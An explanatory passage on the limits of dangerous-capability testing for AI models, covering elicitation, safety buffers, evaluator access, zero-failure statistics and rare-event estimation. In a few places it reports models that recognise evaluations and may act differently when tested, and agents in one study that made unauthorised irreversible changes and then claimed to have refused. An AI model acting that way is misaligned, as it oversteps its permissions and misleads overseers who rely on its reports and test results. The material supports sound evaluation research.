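- If a model does not show a capability in testing, it probably cannot cause harm with that capability.
- Before models develop a dangerous capability, evaluators will see precursors, which are lesser abilities that lead up to it.

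Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can establish the least a model can do, but deny that they can establish the most. They consider both premises poorly supported.

### Whether users could succeed where testers failed

A model that shows no dangerous abilities in testing could still be dangerous if its users are better than the testers at bringing them out. Users far outnumber testers and have far more time. Goldstein and Sastry warn that if finding a dangerous ability depends mainly on the amount of labour, a company with a small testing team may gain false assurance about misuses that the public later discovers. The discovery might not need much skill, since one study they cite improved a model's performance by adding "Take a deep breath" to the start of a request.

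People also build better tools for a model after its tests are over. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a better supporting program and tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original evaluators had made little effort to elicit the model's best performance, and a more careful test would probably underestimate a model by less.

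The tests may also measure the wrong thing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that failure at a proxy task rules out a danger only if anyone able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. If an attacker has another route, a model's failure at the proxy is weak evidence of safety. Evaluators must also have thought of every route attackers would find. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify these assumptions for misuse, with enough help from specialists, but would struggle to do so against a well-resourced state.

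Tests may omit some dangers because nobody imagined them. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts had overlooked. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a mathematical model to explore the effect of missing tests. The model treats test results as a lower estimate of an AI system's true level of danger. In one scenario, the detection rate dropped to 0.1 above a certain level of danger, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to write tests for the more severe dangers. Above that level, the gap between the estimated and true levels widened sharply. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how much real evaluators miss, but it shows that tests designed for familiar dangers could be least accurate for the most dangerous systems.

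The main reply to these objections is that evaluators can have advantages that users lack. They can test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, switch off its filters, use more computing power on each attempt, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the task in question. To assess misuse, they need to find only what people could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do.

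Fine-tuning makes a negative result much stronger. Goldstein and Sastry reason that a model that cannot do a task even after training for it is unlikely to manage it by default, though they add that this is not conclusive. Fine-tuning also needs examples to train on, so it may fail to bring out an ability beyond what people already know how to do.

The evaluators' advantage lasts only while users lack the same means. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model, can remove the refusals and fine-tune it just as the evaluators did. Anyone can do the same if the developer publishes the weights. A safety argument that relies on this advantage therefore also relies on the developer's security. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart considered developers' security far too weak to stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

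They concede that a state might find it easier to pursue its goals without AI than to spend heavily on bringing out a model's abilities. This would change if AI offered new abilities or large savings. AI now seems to offer both for cyberattacks, as Mythos Preview's low-cost search of OpenBSD suggests.

Capability tests also rely on the model doing its best. But some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and may behave differently when they suspect a test, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release that the news agency AAP published in 2026.

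### Warning signs and safety buffers

The premise about precursors matters because developers test at intervals and assume, between tests, that a somewhat stronger model would still be safe. In some cases it is reasonable to expect a warning. A model can presumably write simple programs before it can write complicated ones with hidden backdoors. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks on Firefox before Mythos Preview produced 181.

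Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot count on seeing a precursor before the dangerous ability. The two might appear together because the same improvement causes both. The gap between them might also be shorter than the interval between tests, especially if a new elicitation method suddenly improves both. The Firefox results partly support each side. A warning did come first, but it consisted of only two successes, which a smaller test of Opus 4.6 could easily have missed.

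Developers try to allow for this with a safety buffer, acting at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. It planned to set its warning levels low enough that a model would not become dangerous before the next tests. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy also included an explicit buffer, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied on one implicitly.

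Goldstein and Sastry suggest basing the size of the buffer on how much fine-tuning and similar improvements usually raise a model's performance. If these improvements usually add ten percentage points to a test score, and the developer considers a score of 60% dangerous, it should act at 50%.

But past gains may not predict the next one well. In the CyberSecEval case, better tools raised the score by 66 points, even before repeated attempts. If 71% had been the dangerous level, the developer would have had to act when the model scored 5%. A buffer that wide would probably flag many harmless models, but a much narrower one would have missed GPT-4 Turbo. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap between precursors and dangerous abilities will be, or even whether there will be a gap.

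A sudden jump in capability is less serious for misuse than for some other risks. If a finished model has an unexpected dangerous ability, thorough tests can still find it before release, and the developer can add safeguards or withhold the model. Testing at that point would be too late if someone had already stolen the model, or if it could cause harm by itself during training or internal use. For misuse of a securely held model, the inability argument depends mostly on whether testers can find the dangerous abilities that users would find.

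### How much access outside evaluators get

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their negative tests and outside experts to review them. Outside evaluators also need enough access to test those assumptions for themselves. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed public reports from developers and evaluators and found that this access is often limited. Evaluators can usually send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, but cannot examine the model's internals. They often receive little technical information, and they cannot verify much of it.

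Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they tend to find only obvious problems. SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra later in 2026 took 15 weekdays, still short of the Code's figure.

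To make such arrangements easier to compare, the paper proposes three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests to several versions, including one without refusals; read the model's reasoning; turn filters on and off | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on any data; change how it samples answers; see the probabilities it gives to words and how its filters respond | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
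| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal states; examine its filters directly | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

Developers have sometimes provided parts of AL2. OpenAI has allowed outside evaluators to fine-tune a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their filters and details of how the filters work. But no outside evaluator had piloted the full internal access of AL3 on a closed model. The evidence that such access uncovers abilities missed by ordinary testing comes from models with public weights.

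Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so developers may have given some evaluators more access than the paper records. More access could also let an evaluator leak details that help attackers or competitors, and supervising a longer evaluation takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks, for instance by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

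Limited access weakens the argument that evaluators have advantages over users. A developer can fine-tune its own model for months and test it without any safeguards. An outside evaluator who has a week and can only send requests may have little advantage over a determined customer, who can keep trying for as long as the model is available. The outsider's null result is more independent than the developer's, but the outsider's test is much less likely to have found the capability if it existed. Information from the developer can partly make up for limited access, but it may lack detail. OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement does not let an outsider check how thorough the internal tests were.

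## What zero observed failures can show

A test that finds no failures still limits how often the model can plausibly fail. Suppose an evaluator sends n requests, and each answer independently has the same probability p of being harmful. One answer is safe with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the whole test comes up clean is

(1 − p)^n

A model that fails once in 100 requests has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 requests without a failure, while a model that fails once in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance.

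### The rule of three

To turn a clean run into an upper limit on the failure rate, the evaluator looks for the rate at which such a run would be just surprising enough to doubt. By convention this means a chance of 5%, which gives the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

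James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical researchers in 1983. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the rule puts the upper limit at 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/520), gives 0.57%, about one in 174. If a model gives no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%, or one in 701.

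The 95% confidence describes the method, not the particular model. If the true failure rate were 0.57% or higher, a test of this size would produce no failures at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. The 0.57% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. A model that never fails and a model that fails once in 10,000 requests will both usually pass the test and get the same limit. For 99% confidence, the evaluator replaces the 3 with 4.6, which raises the limit for 520 prompts to 0.88%.

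### False certification

Kaur uses the term "false-certification probability" for the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes a test without failing once. This probability depends on the size of the test and the failure rate the evaluator is worried about.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
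| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To keep the probability of seeing no failures below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for a failure rate of one in 100, 2,995 for one in 1,000 and 29,956 for one in 10,000. The 313 requests in StrongREJECT are enough for a rate of one in 100, but a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass them all 73.1% of the time.

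Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not feasibly confirm the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single system. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

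### Testing a claim that the rate is below a limit

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. Before testing, the evaluator chooses a limit p₀ and assumes that the model's failure rate is at least p₀. The evaluator may reject that assumption only if the test produces so few failures that a model at p₀ would rarely do as well. For a limit of 1% and a 5% chance of error, a test of 299 trials must produce no failures, and a test needs at least 473 trials to allow one.

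A small test cannot show that a model's failure rate is very low, even if the model never fails. A model with a 1% failure rate would produce no failures in 100 trials 37% of the time, so zero failures would not justify claiming that the rate is below 1%. The published negative findings that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi judged underpowered have this kind of weakness.

A test should also be likely to pass a model that meets the limit, which can be difficult if the test allows no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.05%, the chance rises to 86%. An evaluator who expects a model to be only slightly better than the limit therefore does better with a larger test that allows a few failures.

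An evaluator can use a sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop testing as results come in. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at an unacceptable rate than at an acceptable one, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that, for a model without the capability, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than fixing the number in advance, with the same protection against error. The evaluator must set the boundaries before testing starts, because stopping whenever the results look good weakens that protection. Running 40% fewer trials helps when each one is a long cyberattack exercise, but the number needed still rises tenfold each time the rate being tested for falls tenfold.

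Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which raises the chance of at least one error. If ten capabilities were all exactly at the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error equally among the tests, so each of the ten gets 0.5% instead of 5%. For a limit of 1%, this raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from the Simes method, which ranks the results by strength and applies a looser threshold to the weaker ones. This correction is less strict than Bonferroni, but its guarantee depends on how the results are correlated.

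Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made a negative claim of this kind about real use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. They audited about 700,000 samples for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that the audit would recognise any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in about one in 35,000 samples (0.00286%) would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there were ten kinds this common, the chance of missing at least one would therefore be at most 5%.

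The rule of three would have given a limit of about one in 233,000 if there were only one kind of misbehaviour and the audit never missed a case. Williams and colleagues could defend only a limit almost seven times higher, because they allowed for several kinds of misbehaviour and for an audit that might overlook isolated cases. They still had to assume that ten cases are enough for the audit to notice, and they had limited evidence for this. In a retrospective check, the method would have caught one new misbehaviour before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

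### How far a clean run should change an evaluator's mind

An upper limit does not tell an evaluator how much more confident to be that a model is safe. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio that compares a worrying failure rate p with a lower, acceptable rate rp. For a clean run on n prompts, the ratio is

((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

As before, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the worrying rate by this ratio. Kaur sets r at 0.5, so the evaluator always compares a rate with half that rate. Kaur's stated reason is that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

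Suppose an evaluator initially thinks that a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. Observing no failures on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%.

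Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds that a model is safe, given a fixed budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a run with no failures is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so it sets the ceiling on how far the test can raise those odds. Raising that ceiling requires more trials, or trials that better separate safe models from unsafe ones, rather than rescoring or regrouping the same answers.

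Rearranging the likelihood ratio gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

The right value of τ depends on the prior odds and on how much worse a missed failure would be than a false alarm. Kaur sets r to 0.5 and uses the formula to list what a developer can justifiably claim after a given number of tests with no failures.

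| Claim after a clean run | Worrying rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the worrying rate have halved | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at the worrying rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

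A clean run, meaning one with no observed failures, also supports an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, though the limit is high when there are few prompts. A developer that gets a clean run on AdvBench can claim a tenfold reduction in the odds of a 1% failure rate. The same run can't support that claim for a rate of one in 10,000, and supports only an upper limit of one in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that limit instead of reporting that they saw no harmful answers.

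The table is easy to misuse because nobody knows the model's true failure rate. Its columns show rates that an evaluator might want to rule out, so a developer that picks the 1% column is deciding that 1% is the rate that matters. That might be reasonable for help with a minor crime, but for help with a biological weapon, the developer would need to explain why even a rate 100 times lower would be acceptable.

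### The rate below which benchmarks cannot certify safety

The same formula can be turned round to find the lowest rate that a test of feasible size can address. If an evaluator can run at most N independent trials, the boundary is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 trials are feasible and requires only that a clean run halve the odds. The boundary is then a rate of about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below that rate, a clean run of 100,000 trials can't halve the odds, however varied the prompts. Requiring a tenfold reduction in the odds raises the boundary to about one in 22,000.

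Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of chemical or biological misuse falls below the boundary, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. But if one does, larger benchmarks will not help, and the developer has to justify its decision with other evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes more broadly that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

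The figure of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and the real number varies widely between tasks. With the 700,000 samples in OpenAI's audit, the boundary would be about one in 500,000. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million answers from each of their small models, but they did so by repeating only 313 requests. GPT-6 Astra's first working attack on a web browser took 29 hours. Nobody will repeat a test that long 100,000 times, so the boundary for the hardest tasks is probably much higher than Kaur's.

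Whether a clean run is informative also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers will record more failures, which can raise the measured rate enough for a clean run to be informative. A clean run then shows that borderline answers are uncommon. How much it shows about seriously dangerous answers depends on how closely the rates of the two are correlated, which the evaluator would have to establish separately. This limit on what a clean run can show applies to tests that do not distinguish well between safe and unsafe models. Kaur accepts that a search which succeeds much more often against unsafe models than safe ones could give strong evidence from a few attempts.

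### When one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run

If exactly one of the n answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio becomes

(1 / r) × ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^(n − 1)

The first part is the evidence from the failure. When r is 0.5, a failure is twice as likely at the worrying rate as at half that rate. The second part is the evidence from the other n − 1 answers, which were all safe and so favour the lower rate.

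If a test of 520 prompts produces one failure, the 519 safe answers outweigh it when theQuestion is whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. The result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, compared with about 14 for a clean run, meaning one with no failures. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.30. Between 0.01% and 0.005%, the factors are 1.95 and 1.03, so a clean run provides almost no evidence about which rate is right, while a failure still provides some.

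Kaur calculates the "crossing rate", at which the two results carry equal weight in opposite directions, as approximately

ln(1 / r) / (2n(1 − r))

The crossing rate is 0.133% for 520 prompts and about 0.0007% for 100,000, so a clean run on a larger test is worth reporting for rarer failures. At twice the crossing rate, a single failure is no evidence either way, because the evidence from the safe answers exactly offsets it.

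These results depend on the choice of r, some of them heavily. An evaluator who compares the worrying rate with zero, instead of with half that rate, needs half as many clean prompts for the same reduction in the odds. No other choice of r requires fewer prompts, so changing r could lower Kaur's boundary from about one in 72,000 to one in 144,000 but no further. Comparing the worrying rate with one that is only 10% lower requires about five times as many prompts as comparing it with half the rate.

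The weight of a single failure depends much more on the choice of alternative rate. With r at 0.5, one failure can favour the worrying rate by at most a factor of two, however rare failures are supposed to be. If the alternative is a rate ten times lower, the maximum is ten, and the crossing rate for 520 prompts rises to about 0.25%. If the alternative is a model that cannot produce the harmful answer at all, one genuine failure rules it out. A comparison with half the rate suits a developer that claims to have made a model safer, but it provides little evidence about whether a dangerous capability exists.

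### What eight public test suites could detect

Kaur also audited eight widely used test suites by calculating how often each would detect that one model fails half as often as another. If the worse model failed 1% of the time, the chance of detecting the difference would range from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. The chance would be 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model to reach the customary 80%. If the worse model failed 8% of the time, half of the suites would reach 80%.

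Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so a run with no failures on any of them could in principle support a limit of 1%. None has enough prompts to support a limit of 0.1%.

Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, anchored them to published estimates, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could detect if their prompts were suitable, but it does not rank the suites.

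### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse its near-copies. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask how to make a bomb. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured how similar the prompts within a set are. At a moderately strict threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts had no near-duplicate, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates than AdvBench, at 16%.

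Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variation that lies between groups. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a similar correction as a sliding scale. If answers within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, each prompt counts as a separate observation.

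Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. A set of 520 prompts is then about as informative as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. But positive correlation always makes a clean run more likely at a given failure rate, so ignoring it makes the test seem more reassuring than it is.

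Measured correlations can be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) studied damage done by AI agents in simulated business software and found a correlation of 0.21 between repeated runs of the same task. Both figures describe repeated attempts at one prompt or task, so they are only a rough guide to the correlation between different prompts built from one template.

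Repeating and rewording prompts is still useful, because a model can fail on a prompt it has just handled safely. Khurdi found no task on which a model did damage every time. Among 13 combinations of model and task that had produced damage, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, and at that rate an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five wordings of each request. One wording revealed on average 53% of the unsafe cases that the five together revealed, and three wordings revealed 85%. A test with five wordings of each of 100 requests therefore provides more evidence than 100 independent trials but less than 500.

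Readers can correct for correlation only if developers report what they counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, as Kaur describes it, reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number is between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. The missing figure matters more for predicting harm in use, because users receive individual responses. In nine such documents from several developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information about correlation.

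### Failures that the grader misses

The upper limit on the failure rate also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the recorded rate is half the true rate, and the limit from 520 clean prompts doubles to about 1.15%. Khurdi checked for damage by comparing the database before and after each run. In some runs, models from one family made an unauthorised, irreversible change and then said they had refused. A grader that read only the transcript would have recorded those runs as safe refusals. More runs would not have corrected the mistake, because the grader would have repeated it.

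### Test prompts unlike real requests

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. A model that refuses every harmful request in English but answers every one in another language would pass an English test of any size, and the result would not show how often it fails for users who write in the other language. More generally, Kaur argues that zero failures in a test place no upper limit on failures in real use unless the evaluator has some reason to think the test resembles that use.

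To measure the difference, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attackers' requests, which matters most for misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

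In OpenAI's data, a clean test missed real changes in model behaviour. Williams and colleagues compared four models' results on the company's "Challenging Prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, with the models' behaviour after release. All four had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the prompts about extremism. In real use, the rate of unsafe answers about extremism was 0.1 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Ruling out even the highest of these rates on ordinary requests would take about 65,000 answers without a failure. But OpenAI chose the prompts because they were difficult, so a well-matched set should have produced failures much more often than ordinary use does.

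Models can also distinguish many tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, a larger test will only measure the model's test behaviour more precisely.

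*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a theoretical paper by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when a finite set of tests can support a guarantee across several environments at once. They find that the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ. An evaluator would still have to know which environments to include, and attackers can create new ones.

Replaying real conversations with a new model removes much of the mismatch between tests and ordinary use, but rare failures are still hard to find. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million.

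## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

If a test produces no failures, counting them gives an estimated rate of zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton call the task of telling such rates apart "low probability estimation" in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Even when some failures appear, counting takes many samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million answers.

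Researchers have tried several ways to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They can sample where failures are common and correct for the bias this introduces, reach the failure through a series of less rare steps, or measure a trend where failures are common and extend it to where they are rare.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a model gives the answer x to a certain request with probability p(x), and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Now take a second source of answers, called the proposal, which gives the answer x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

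P(harmful) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the proposal. An evaluator can therefore estimate it by importance sampling, which means drawing n answers from the proposal, giving each harmful one the weight p(x)/q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n. In several of the studies below, the proposal is a research copy of the model with weaker safeguards.

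Suppose a model has only one harmful answer to a request and gives it once in 100,000 tries, while the copy gives it once in ten. Each time the copy produces that answer, the weight is 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 answers from the copy should contain about 100 harmful ones, with a total weight of 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00001, the correct rate for the original model. The original model itself would probably have produced no harmful answers in a sample of that size.

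Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the error of such an estimate. As a fraction of the true probability squared, its variance is

(1/n) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

where r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful answers differs from the original model's mix, and is zero if the two are the same. In the example, r is 0.1 and D is zero, so 1,000 samples give a typical error of about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 11 million answers to do as well.

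The method works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can. Even then, the estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal produces some of them too rarely. Suppose the model in the example has a second harmful answer, which it gives nine times in 100,000 but the copy gives only once in a million. The model's true rate of harmful answers is then one in 10,000. Estimates from samples of 1,000 of the copy's answers are still correct on average, but 99.9% of samples will miss the second answer and give an estimate of about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the remaining samples, the second answer will appear with a weight of 90, and the estimate will be about 9%, which is 900 times too high.

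A typical run would not reveal the error, because all its harmful answers would have the same small weight and the estimate would look stable. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot confirm from the observed weights that the proposal covers the harmful answers nobody has seen.

Long answers make the problem worse. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for an answer's probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The weight is therefore also a product, with one factor per token. If the original model and the copy differed by 1% in the same direction on every token, the weight of a 1,000-token answer would be about 21,000 times larger or smaller than if they agreed.

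The same identity works for requests, with p(x) as the probability that request x comes up. The evaluator samples more heavily from the requests most likely to cause a failure. This requires knowing p(x) for each request, which an evaluator does for an artificial set of requests but not for requests from real users.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. It needs a score s that rises as an answer gets closer to failure, and a series of thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, leading up to the level τ that counts as failure:

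P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability that an answer reaches the next threshold, given that it reached the previous one. A probability of one in a million can be written as the product of six factors of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure.

Eshra and colleagues used splitting to estimate the probability of runaway output, defined as at least 20,000 tokens, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 random prompts and scores each response by its length. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. RareTrap kept the 100 prompts that produced them and made small random changes to obtain 900 more, rejecting any change that made the response shorter than 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the responses in this second set had at least 1,719 tokens. The next threshold, found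 in the same way, was 8,118 tokens, and about 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one in 3,000.

The whole procedure took 3,700 responses. Sampling that many responses to random prompts would have produced only about one response of 20,000 tokens or more, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The advantage over direct sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, six levels of this size would take 5,500 responses, while direct sampling would take a million on average to produce one failure.

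Splitting depends heavily on the score. Response length is an ideal score because a response has to pass 10,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000, but many serious failures have no such intermediate points. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data. An evaluator can tell afterwards whether this happened, but there may be no natural measure of how close the agent came. Refusals could cause the same difficulty in misuse tests. If a model refuses nearly every version of a request outright, all the refusals may get the same score, and the evaluator has no basis for choosing which versions to keep.

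### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested their methods on a problem simple enough that they could know the right answers. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. A layer is one stage of a model's processing, and modern models have dozens. They fed the models random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words, Spanish words and fragments of computer code, choosing each token independently. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.

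To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs from each source. For each model and source, they then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. Direct sampling with so few runs would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

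Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One raised the probability of tokens that favored the rare output, treating each position separately. The other changed whole inputs step by step, so it could account for combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. They think this is because tokens interact in more complicated ways in larger models.

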